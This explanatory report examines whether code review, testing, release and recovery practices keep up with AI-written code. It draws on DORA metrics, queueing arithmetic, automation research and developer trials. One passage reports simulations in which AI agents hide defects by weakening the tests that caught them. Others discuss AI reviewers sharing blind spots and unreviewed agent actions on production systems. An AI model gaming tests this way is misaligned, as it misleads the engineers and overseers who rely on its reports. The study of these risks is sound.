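# AI adoption and engineering practice: whether requirements, testing, review and recovery keep pace, and what fails when they do not

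## How software is specified, reviewed, released and repaired

Software delivery means turning a decision about what a program should do into a running version that people rely on, and maintaining it afterwards. Over several decades, software teams have developed the habits of writing down what they want, testing the code, asking a colleague to read it, releasing it in a controlled way, watching it run, and going back to the earlier version when something breaks. AI tools now write much of the code at some companies, and some companies also let AI act on the systems where the code runs. Each habit catches a different kind of mistake, so whether checking and repair have kept up with the writing of code depends on all of them.

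### One change, from requirement to rollback

Suppose an online shop's payment service can refund only whole orders, and the shop's managers want to let customers return part of an order. The change is small, perhaps fifty lines of code, but it affects how much money the shop refunds.

Software development starts with a requirement, a statement of what the service should do. For example, a shop may require that customers who return some of their items get back what they paid for them. This is ambiguous when a discount applies to the whole order. Suppose a customer buys shoes for €80 and socks for €20, uses a €10 voucher, pays €90, and returns the socks. The shop could refund €20, the listed price, or €18, if it spreads the voucher over both items in proportion to their prices (20 − 10 × 20/100). If it refunds listed prices, a customer who later returns the shoes as well gets back €100 on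 an order that cost her €90. Working through such cases, and writing down a limit that must always hold (refunds on an order never exceed the payment), is the easiest way to catch mistakes in the requirement itself rather than in the code.

A developer or an AI tool then writes the code and its tests, which are small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. One test checks that the refund for the socks is €18. Older tests check that refunds for whole orders are unchanged, and a slower set runs the payment service against a practice copy of the card company's system. Tests catch coding mistakes and changes that break existing features, but they are poor at catching a misread requirement, because a developer or tool that misreads the requirement as a €20 refund will write a test that expects €20, and the code will pass it.

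Next the developer opens a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that colleagues look at before anyone merges it (accepts it into the shared codebase). The reviewer looks for problems the author did not think of. A good reviewer might ask what happens if the connection drops just after the card company has paid, and the service, having received no answer, sends the refund a second time. No test covers that case because nobody had thought of it. Review also means that at least two people now know how refunds work. Code in use that nobody responsible for it fully understands is called comprehension debt, and the problems it causes tend to surface during an outage. A reviewer can also approve a change without commenting, so researchers often count substantive reviews, meaning human reviews that include a written comment. A comment is still only a rough sign that someone read the code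 with care.

After the merge, an automated pipeline rebuilds the service, reruns the tests and puts the new version into production, the live system that customers use. Careful teams send the new version only a small part of the traffic at first, say one refund in a hundred. This catches faults that appear only with real data, such as an old order in a currency that no test included, while the damage is still small. Limits on access matter most at release, because any person or program that can change production directly can bypass all the earlier checks.

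Monitoring is meant to catch defects that earlier checks missed. The service logs each refund and alerts the engineer on duty if errors rise or if the refunds on any order exceed the payment. The second alert is possible only because someone wrote down that limit at the start. A monitor that checked only for crashes would miss overpayments if the service kept running normally.

When the alert comes, the engineer rolls the service back to its earlier working state. A developer then merges a revert, a change that undoes the faulty one in the codebase, so that the next release does not bring the fault back. The rollback does not recover money already paid out, so someone has to work out which customers received too much. If the new version also changed the database, the old one may no longer work with it. The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva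 minute, dar poate crea probleme*, gives this as a reason for caution about AI agents that recommend going back to an earlier version. Full repair requires backups and a record of what changed, which the team must have in place before the failure.

### Grounds for trusting a running system

Operational trust means willingness to let a system run. Owners have good reason to trust a system this way when they can say what it should do, notice when it does something else, stop it, and restore what it changed. The shop does this with the written refund limit, the alert on overpayment, a switch that turns off partial refunds, and the backups and payment records that staff can use to correct accounts.

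This is a working definition, not an industry standard, and it has no score attached, but anyone can check a particular system against it. It leaves out a common reason for trusting software, a long run without trouble, which is evidence that faults are rare but gives little idea of how much harm the next one will do. The abilities can also fail separately. A team with excellent alerts but no usable backup will learn of a data loss within seconds and still be unable to undo it. People often let systems run with none of these abilities in place, so their willingness to do so and their grounds for it need separate evidence.

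### Measures of speed and failure

The usual terms for measuring software delivery come from DORA, Google Cloud's DevOps Research and Assessment programme, which surveys software teams every year. Suppose the payment team makes 60 releases in a month of 20 working days. Three of them fail and need immediate repair, and the repairs take 20, 40 and 90 minutes. Six of the 60 are unplanned releases that the team makes only to fix problems in production.

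| Measure | Meaning | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput | How many changes a team completes or releases in a given time | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 releases a day |
| Change failure rate | Share of releases that cause a failure needing repair | 3 ÷ 60 = 5% |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned repairs | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| Time to restore service | Average time from a failure to a working service | (20 + 40 + 90) ÷ 3 = 50 minutes |

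Delivery instability is DORA's term for how often releases fail or force unplanned repair work. Nathen Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, places the change failure rate and the rework rate under it, so the shop's instability consists of its 5% change failure rate and 10% rework rate. The rework rate is usually higher, as RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) points out, because teams make more unplanned releases than outright failed ones.

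These definitions have changed. "Time to restore service" once covered any outage, including one caused by a power cut in a data centre. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) explains that DORA narrowed it in 2023 to recovery from failed releases and renamed it "failed deployment recovery time". According to RedMonk, DORA then moved it from the stability measures to the throughput measures in 2024. Recovery times from 2022 and 2025 may therefore not be comparable, even for the same team.

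The definition of change failure rate also varies by source. DORA counts releases that need immediate intervention. The CD Foundation (2025), an industry body for continuous delivery, counts changes that result in a fault, incident or rollback. If the shop's 60 releases carry 180 changes, its three failures are 5% of releases but only 1.7% of changes. A small display fault that can wait until the next planned release would count as a failure under the CD Foundation's definition but not under DORA's.

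Rates and counts are also easy to confuse. If the shop doubles its releases and keeps its failure rate at 5%, it has six failures a month to repair instead of three. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai said in October 2026 that code submissions had risen by 30% and rollbacks had fallen by a third in the four weeks since Google launched Argon, a Gemini model that its engineers use as a coding agent. If he meant the number of rollbacks, then rollbacks per submission roughly halved (0.67 ÷ 1.30 = 0.51). If he meant the rate, the number fell by only about 13% (1.30 × 0.67 = 0.87). Either would be an improvement, but Mint adds that the figures do not establish how much of it is due to AI or whether it will last. Four weeks is also a short time for faults to surface.

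Harvey warns against making the measures targets, because people then start to game them. He also recommends using them for one application or service at a time, and warns that blending them across teams can mislead. Company-wide and industry-wide averages do blend them. These averages still have some value, but they make it easy to mistake differences between teams for effects of AI.

### Suggesting code, writing changes, acting on live systems

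"Using AI" in software work covers three activities that put the checks under strain in different places.

In the oldest form of AI-assisted coding, the tool proposes the next few lines as the developer types, and the developer accepts or rejects them. A person still decides how a feature, such as a refund, should work and sees every line as it goes in. Testing, review and release carry on as before.

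A developer can hand a whole code change to a coding agent, an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step programming work. The agent edits the files, runs the tests and opens the pull request. The reviewer may then be the first person to read the code closely, and if they only skim it, no one will have done so. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, describes Google's move from code completion to coding agents, which handle jobs such as migrating a large codebase. Jacobs also reports an internal target at Meta for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be agent-assisted as of the fourth quarter of 2025.

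AI can also act on live systems. An agent with access to production might investigate an outage, change a setting, delete records or roll back a release. Its changes take effect as soon as the command runs, without prior review unless someone has added an approval step. Without that step, the company relies on limits to the agent's access and on being able to undo its changes. Playtech cites a 2026 report by PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, that found 44% of surveyed organisations required human involvement when AI repairs problems that directly affect customers. The other 56% may include both companies that let AI make such repairs alone and companies that don't use it for repairs at all, so the figure is a poor guide to how much freedom agents have.

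Evidence about one of these activities is a poor guide to the others. An experiment with code suggestions is of little use for predicting whether an agent will delete a database, and such a deletion doesn't show that AI writes poor code. Surveys that ask only whether people "use AI" don't distinguish between these activities.

### The pace of AI, and what the figures count

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024; by June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could handle tasks of 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview tasks of at least 16 hours. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures this "time horizon", estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Anthropic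 says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. In a 2026 survey by the software company Atlassian, described in IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*, 95% of developers said their organisations actively use AI in engineering.

METR's headline measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore fails about half of tasks that long, and someone has to identify the failures.

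The companies themselves report the shares of code written by AI. Anthropic published its figure in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution" or indicate how much of the code reaches production without human edits. Anthropic, which sells the coding agent in question, acknowledges there that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics. In June, as The Decoder reports, Anthropic said that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and conceded that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. For the three months to the end of September, the multiple was more than 45, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Without the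 missing definition, outsiders cannot tell whether output rose that much in one quarter or Anthropic counted differently.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* describes human developers reviewing Google's AI-generated code. But Pichai's own phrase, quoted in Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says*, was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", and engineers could approve code after reading it closely or only glancing at it.

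Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* collects claims from about a dozen firms and notes that some count new code, others shipped code or AI-assisted work. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) points out that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry. The closest substitute is a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. According to Mint, Pichai no longer considers the percentage meaningful, because AI has some part in nearly every line that Google ships. AI's share of code is almost certainly rising, but none of these figures shows how much of the code a person has read and understood.

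### Practice lag

Practice lag is the period when AI has changed the volume or nature of the work but the practices that check and repair it have not yet changed to match. If coding agents let the payment team open three times as many pull requests and the same two people review them, review is lagging. Changes in the nature of the work are harder to spot than changes in volume. For years, a team may have relied on an unwritten assumption that whoever wrote the refund code could explain it during an overnight incident. Once an agent writes the code, the team loses that safeguard, even if the number of pull requests stays the same.

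To show practice lag, an investigator needs evidence that the work changed and the checks did not, and preferably also a failure that better-matched checks would have caught. Not every failure involving AI is a case of lag, since shops were paying refunds twice long before coding agents existed. A company that adds tests and reviewers as fast as it adds code has no lag, no matter how much of that code AI writes.

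DORA has long found, in Harvey's summary, that teams that do well on speed also tend to do well on stability, rather than trading one for the other. AI seems to have disturbed that pattern. Harvey reports in *DORA 2025* that it improves throughput but often reduces stability where a team's foundations are weak. He told TechTarget he was not surprised that throughput improved first, because the pressure is always to move faster and "stability kind of comes second". On that view, instability should fall again as teams adapt. But if AI-written changes are riskier in themselves, better practice might limit the damage without removing its source, and a single year's figures cannot show which explanation is right.

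Late measurements make this harder. Harvey calls the delivery measures lagging indicators of a team's practices, meaning that they reflect past performance. According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic describes a similar problem. The data it uses to judge the pace of its own AI development arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it has happened. A payment team, for example, can count its merged pull requests the same evening, but an overpayment that triggers no alert may stay hidden until the accountants close the quarter. Until then, the team's figures show more releases and no increase in failures.

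## Why faster code writing can outrun review, testing and repair

Queueing theory, the arithmetic of failures, economic history and research on industrial automation each give a reason to expect engineering practice to lag behind AI adoption in many teams. Each argument rests on premises that may be false for a particular team.

### Queues at review

Suppose one reviewer on the payment team can handle an average of 10 pull requests a day, and developers open 7. The reviewer has time to spare, but pull requests still wait, because several may arrive at once and some take much longer to read than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, arrivals and review times vary at random and the reviewer takes one pull request at a time. The mean time from opening a pull request to finishing its review is then:

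mean time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With 7 pull requests arriving a day, the wait is 1 ÷ (10 − 7), or a third of a day. With 9.5 it is 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5), or two days, so just over a third more work makes the wait six times as long. With 14 the formula no longer applies, because more arrive than the 10 that can be reviewed each day. The backlog grows by 4 pull requests a day and reaches about 80 after a month of 20 working days.

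Faster code writing can outrun review if AI raises the number of changes developers submit, a person must review every change, and review capacity grows more slowly than the number of changes. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) connects this argument to Goldratt's Theory of Constraints, the management principle that speeding up any step other than the bottleneck does not raise the output of the whole system. A practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) similarly argues that review capacity grows with the number of reviewers, while AI multiplies what each developer can produce.

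No team can let its review backlog grow indefinitely. It can add reviewers, though they first have to learn the system. It can also review faster. If 14 changes arrive each day and a reviewer handles 15 instead of 10, a change takes a day on average to get through review, but the reviewer has a third less time for each one. The team can merge some changes unreviewed or leave them to an automated reviewer. Or it can submit fewer changes and give up some of the speed it adopted AI for. Any of these will shorten the queue, so a short queue is poor evidence that people are reading the code. The load on each reviewer is more informative, and *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that this load doubled at one company.

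The easiest premise to challenge is that faster coding leads to more changes. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated a team of eight developers and two reviewers with unlimited work to do. When AI wrote three-quarters of the changes, the median time from first commit (the first saved piece of a change) to release rose from 15.7 to 17.4 hours. When AI wrote all of them, the reviewers reached their limit and the mean wait for review rose from 2.8 hours to 72. A better-equipped team with four reviewers sped up from 5.6 hours to 4.9 when AI wrote three-quarters of the changes. When Alenezi let AI shorten the coding without increasing the number of changes, the delay in the two-reviewer team disappeared. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured its AI parameters directly. They suggest that queues are a danger mainly for teams that use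 the time saved to submit more changes and have little spare review capacity.

### More changes, more failures

Failures can increase even if no queue forms. At a constant 5% failure rate, doubling the changes from 100 to 200 doubles the failures from 5 to 10.

Even more defects escape if the checks also get worse. Suppose 100 changes contain 100 defects and the team's checks catch 60% of them, so 40 escape. If AI doubles both the changes and the defects, and the share caught falls to 40%, then 120 escape. That is three times as many, because there are twice as many defects and the share that escapes has risen by half, from 40% to 60%.

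Reviewers might catch a smaller share of defects for several reasons. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* theorizes that a heavier load reduces reviewers' motivation, which makes them review less deeply. Larger changes are also harder to check. Alenezi assumes that reviewers find 35% of the defects in a change of up to 100 lines and 17.5% in one of 400 lines. For AI-written code, the assumed share is a fifth lower, or 14% for a 400-line change, because such code tends to look clean. These figures are guesses, but it is plausible that reviewers catch a smaller share of defects in larger changes and in AI-written code.

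Putting more changes into each release also makes the release more likely to fail. If each change has an independent 5% chance of breaking a release, a release with two changes fails 9.75% of the time (1 − 0.95²) and one with four changes fails 18.5% of the time. A team that doubles its changes but keeps its release schedule will therefore have a higher change failure rate, even if the code is no worse. In Alenezi's simulation, faster coding contributed more to the rise in that rate than extra defects in AI-written code did. Smaller, more frequent releases lower the rate. When AI agents helped the weaker simulated team test, release and repair its software, its change failure rate fell from 23.5% to 16.7%, but its failures per week fell only from 0.85 to 0.81.

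This argument assumes that AI-written changes contain about as many defects as human ones. If they contained half as many, 200 AI-written changes would have no more defects than 100 human ones. A good automated test suite may also catch the same share of defects at any volume. Alenezi reran the model with 600 sets of assumptions, some of which made AI's code up to 20% less prone to defects than human code, and the failure rate still rose in about 97% of them. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one pessimistic number, but every run used the same model.

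### Waiting for reorganised work

A new technology can also disappoint because everything around it was designed for the old one. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, asked why measured productivity was growing slowly despite rapid innovation in microelectronics and communications, and compared the situation with the electrification of factories. As the blog post *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises his account, factories gained almost nothing when they only swapped the power source and kept the overhead shafts that drove their machines. The gains came when each machine had its own small motor, which let factories remove the shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

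*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) formalizes this idea. General-purpose technologies such as computers and AI need complementary investments in new processes, products, business models and skills, and national accounts miss much of this investment. Suppose ten engineers normally finish 100 features a year, and two of them spend a year building a better test system. Measured output falls to 80, although the company now owns something valuable. If the ten then finish 130 features the next year, productivity seems to have jumped by more than 60%, because nobody counted the test system as output. Measured growth is too low at first and too high later, which gives the J shape.

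After adjusting for uncounted investment related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put US productivity at the end of 2017 at 15.9% above the official level. A working paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

The original J-curve describes mismeasured productivity and does not predict outages. Applying it to software reliability also requires assuming that the missing investments include tests, review rules and means of recovery, and that working without them causes failures. DORA has used the curve to explain an early dip after companies adopt AI, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026).

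This argument lets a company excuse any bad year as the bottom of the J. An upturn depends on the company making the investments, and David stresses in *COMPUTER AND DYNAMO*, a longer version of his paper, that such transitions take a long time and depend on circumstances and earlier choices. Alenezi gave the simulated teams some ability to learn, and their failure rates still did not recover within 28 weeks of adopting AI, largely because of the slow learning rate assumed in the model. Real teams might adapt faster, and the history of factories may be a poor guide to their pace, since changing a release pipeline is much easier than replacing a building.

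### People overseeing automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers of industrial plants who regard human operators as unreliable try to replace them with machines, but leave them the tasks the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators must then watch for trouble and take over when it comes, and automation makes them worse at both.

Skills fade without practice, so a formerly expert operator may be clumsy at the controls after a long time only watching, just when an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to step in suddenly cannot. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than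 about half an hour when very little happens. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to reject.

Software teams face similar problems. A reviewer can approve a pull request as inattentively as an operator copies a reading, and an engineer who has never worked on the refund code may have to repair it at 3 a.m. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned through manual control, which later operators would lack. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) similarly predicts that using AI to automate entry-level work will remove the practice through which people learn to check that work. The paper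 presents an economic model, so it explains how this could happen but does not show that it has.

*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, which weakens this evidence. The study did not measure the code's quality over time,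 and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more approvals would be rational if the agents had improved.

Code review also differs from watching a control panel because a pull request does not change while the reviewer reads it twice, runs it or asks for an explanation. Some of Bainbridge's remedies have clear equivalents in software too. She recommended alarms for rare events and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, and a software team can use alerts and automatic rollback. She also suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift, and developers might similarly keep writing some code themselves. She argued that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, and that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. By that reasoning, an AI agent that rarely fails could be harder to supervise than one that fails every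 day.

### Why the lag might be short, or worth accepting

All four arguments are open to the objection that AI agents can also write tests, fix failed builds, review changes and diagnose outages. If agents speed up checking and repair as much as coding, the lag may be short or never appear.

Alenezi's simulation gives some support to the view that faster code writing can outrun repair. When agents helped test, release and repair software, the median recovery time from a failed release fell from 8.9 hours to 5.6 for the weaker team and from 2.3 to 1.6 for the stronger one. When AI also wrote three-quarters of the changes, recovery took 7.7 and 2.0 hours, still less than without AI. But failures per week more than doubled, from 0.85 to 1.78 for the weaker team and from 0.31 to 0.84 for the stronger one. Faster repair did not make up for these extra failures in the simulation. Multiplying failures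 by median recovery time gives a rough total of weekly recovery hours, which rose from 7.6 without AI to 13.7 with it for the weaker team, and from 0.7 to 1.7 for the stronger one.

An agent may also hide a defect while appearing to fix it, for example by weakening the test that detected it. Alenezi assumes in a simulation that agents do this with 15% of the defects they handle. When the share was below 5%, agents lowered the stronger team's failure rate in every run, but when it was 20% or more, they did so in only 2.5% of runs. A strong test suite does not remove this risk by itself, because finding more defects gives an agent more opportunities to hide one.

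Automated review could shorten the queue, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code. Suppose the writing agent's own checks and a separate AI reviewer each miss 40% of defects. If their misses are independent, 16% get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If they have the same blind spots, 40% do, and the second check makes people more confident without catching any more defects. Catalini and colleagues warn of shared blind spots, and *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains when one model approves another's work. It also points out that making people read every line would limit agents to the speed of human review, and it proposes matching checks to risk. A risky change might need tests written by people as well as AI, approval from the code's owners, and a trial on a small part of the traffic.

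So far, AI review does not seem to have removed the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and tested whether using AI review, or seeing its comments, was correlated with difficulty coping with the volume of reviews. The results did not support the claim that AI review eliminates this difficulty. Such a correlation could still miss a real benefit if the most overloaded teams are the most eager to try AI review.

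Some extra failures may also be worth accepting. The Agile Admin's *DORA AI Coding Report Breakdown* (2025) compares them with cloud outages. Many companies accept an occasional outage because it costs less than running their systems in several regions. Similarly, a company might profit from shipping more software even if more of it fails.

Suppose an average change is worth €1,000 to a company and an average failure costs it €10,000. If 5% of changes fail, going from 100 changes to 200 adds €100,000 in value and €50,000 in failure costs. The company gains from the extra changes as long as an average failure costs less than €20,000. But if its checks get worse and failures rise from 5 to 15 instead of 10, the break-even cost falls to €10,000, and the extra failures cancel the whole gain.

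Averages can mislead because one lost database may cost more than hundreds of small faults. The cost may also fall on people outside the company. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms can find it profitable to deploy AI's work unchecked because they keep the gains while others bear much of the risk. The economic case for accepting failures is therefore strongest when they are small, reversible and paid for by the company itself, such as a misaligned button in the shop's own stock-keeping tool, and much weaker for code that charges customers' cards.

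### What each argument predicts in data

| Argument | Expected if it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | Longer waits for review, or shallower, skipped or automated reviews, especially where reviewers were already busy | More changes, with no increase in waiting and no loss of depth in human review |
| Volume against rate | More failures per week even where the failure rate is flat | Failures per week stay level as changes increase |
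| Complementary investment | Problems that fade over time, and sooner in teams that reorganise testing and release | Teams that reorganise do no better than those that don't |
| Human oversight | Reviewers miss more known defects as they get used to AI's work, and engineers take longer to diagnose faults in code they did not write | Reviewers comment less but catch as many known defects |
| Short or absent lag | Escaped defects and recovery times fall as teams use AI for checking and repair | Coding speeds up, but defects and repair work pile up |

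A rise in failures alone would fit several of these explanations. To separate them, Alenezi recommends recording the number of failures per week as well as failure rates, and timing coding, review and release separately. Alenezi also recommends distinguishing code that AI wrote from actions that AI agents took. In the simulated data, reliably detecting a rise of about four percentage points in the change failure rate required about 50 teams observed for a year. Testing whether strong engineering practices reduce that rise required nearly 400 teams. Both figures are for error-free records, so a study of real companies would need more teams.

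## Experiments with developers and tests of coding agents

Teams that adopt AI early may differ from other teams in skill, habits and the software they build, so a difference in their results may not be due to AI. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning AI at random to developers or to their tasks. Tests of coding agents involve no developers and give every agent the same problems. Both methods isolate causes better than company records do, but they use small pieces of work, and most of these studies measure speed or whether code passes tests rather than failures after release.

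### How much time AI saves

The early trials found large time savings on small programs. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes one in which programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the developer types. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) report in *Echoes of AI* that, among 95 freelancers, those with Copilot finished 55.8% faster on average. They add that the trial was GitHub's own research and had not appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

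*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Their tasks took 19% longer with it, but afterwards they still believed that it had cut their time by 20%.

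The slowdown is a historical result because the tools tested are now out of date. The gap between developers' estimates and the measured results still matters, since surveys of AI in software work often ask developers for this kind of estimate.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

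| METR trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so they are consistent with a useful saving or none. METR considers even these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI.

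A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers keep back tasks where it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer keeps back four of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial covers only six tasks, and the total falls from 12 hours to 11, a saving of 8%.

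METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The first trial may also have had this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

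Some developers in the second trial told METR that the quality of their finished work, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Completion times cannot show whether they wrote fewer tests with AI or more. If they wrote fewer, some of the time saved is work passed on to someone else, but if they wrote more, the trial understates the benefit of AI.

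### Whether another developer can change the code

Borg and colleagues tested whether using AI to write code makes work harder for the next developer. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without AI. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, the developers who received it should have taken longer.

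The experiment showed no significant difference in time between developers who inherited AI-assisted code and the others. The median was 136 minutes for those who inherited AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Quality scores for the final code did not differ significantly either.

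This is weak evidence that the burden is absent. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 developers in the second phase to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the 75 they had, the chance was about 57%, and about 17% for a small effect. The times are also rough, because nearly half of all participants worked in more than one sitting and many had to estimate their hours afterwards. In a second analysis, Borg and colleagues estimated a 76% probability that code from habitual AI users made the next developer faster. That probability fell to about 38% when they started from a pessimistic assumption about AI, so the result depends heavily on the starting assumption.

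The first phase produced the more striking result, a median time saving of 30.7% with AI. But Borg and colleagues assigned people in that phase partly by their preference for working with AI, so the saving may partly reflect differences between the people in each group.

The experiment also excluded solutions that failed its acceptance tests, which a busy team might have merged anyway. It ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and nobody handed the whole task to an agent. The amount of code some developers added was an early hint of what agents might change. Four developers with AI added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library. This code scored high, but a reviewer would still have had to decide what to do with so much of it.

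In both groups, the second developer was unfamiliar with the code. That makes the comparison of the code itself fair, but it leaves out what is lost when the developer who submitted a change can no longer explain it. That loss may matter more to the refund team.

### Whether people understand what AI helped them write

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the full answer. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on the library without AI.

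The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010). The reported effect size and the two groups of 26 imply a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 points, so the loss is probably real but could be small. The group with AI was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors, and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, much as Bainbridge's plant operators learned by running the plant.

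Quiz scores varied with how people used AI. Those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged between 24% and 39%, depending on the pattern of use. Those who asked for explanations, or asked only about concepts, averaged between 65% and 86%. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, writes in its summary that the way people used AI influenced what they retained. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main result, because each pattern had only two to seven people and participants chose how to use AI. The more curious ones may have asked better questions and also learned more.

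A quiz on an unfamiliar library, taken within the hour, is only a rough measure of how well developers would understand their own company's payment service. It is hard to say whether the loss of understanding at work would be larger or smaller. Experienced developers may need less practice to understand a change in a familiar codebase, but they may also delegate for months rather than half an hour. Newer models don't make this result obsolete as they do the result of a speed trial, because the quiz measures what the person knows. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with coding agents, because people no longer have to work out what to ask, but they did not test this.

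None of these trials measured how well people spot faults in AI-written changes. A direct test would plant known faults in a set of pull requests, randomly vary whether AI or a person wrote the code and whether the reviewer knew which, and count the faults that reviewers found. The debugging questions test a related skill, but the exercises were small and participants knew there was something to find, whereas a reviewer of the refund change must first suspect that something is wrong.

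### What a passing test suite proves

If reviewers are the bottleneck, one option is to rely on tests instead. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, and calls their scores on SWE-bench the most direct evidence of their capability. This benchmark is a fixed set of automatically scored problems, each taken from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent is given the issue description and the code from before the fix, and must write a change. The change is then run against tests the agent never sees. It passes if the tests that used to fail now succeed and the ones that already succeeded still do.

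According to *The End of Code Review*, GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of SWE-bench problems when first tested. By late 2025, the best agents solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version that engineers had checked by hand.

A passing test suite proves only that the code gives the expected results for the tested inputs, in the environment where the tests ran. Faulty code can therefore pass, as with the shop's refund tests. Tests can also reject correct code, and OpenAI has found both problems in the benchmarks it used to rely on.

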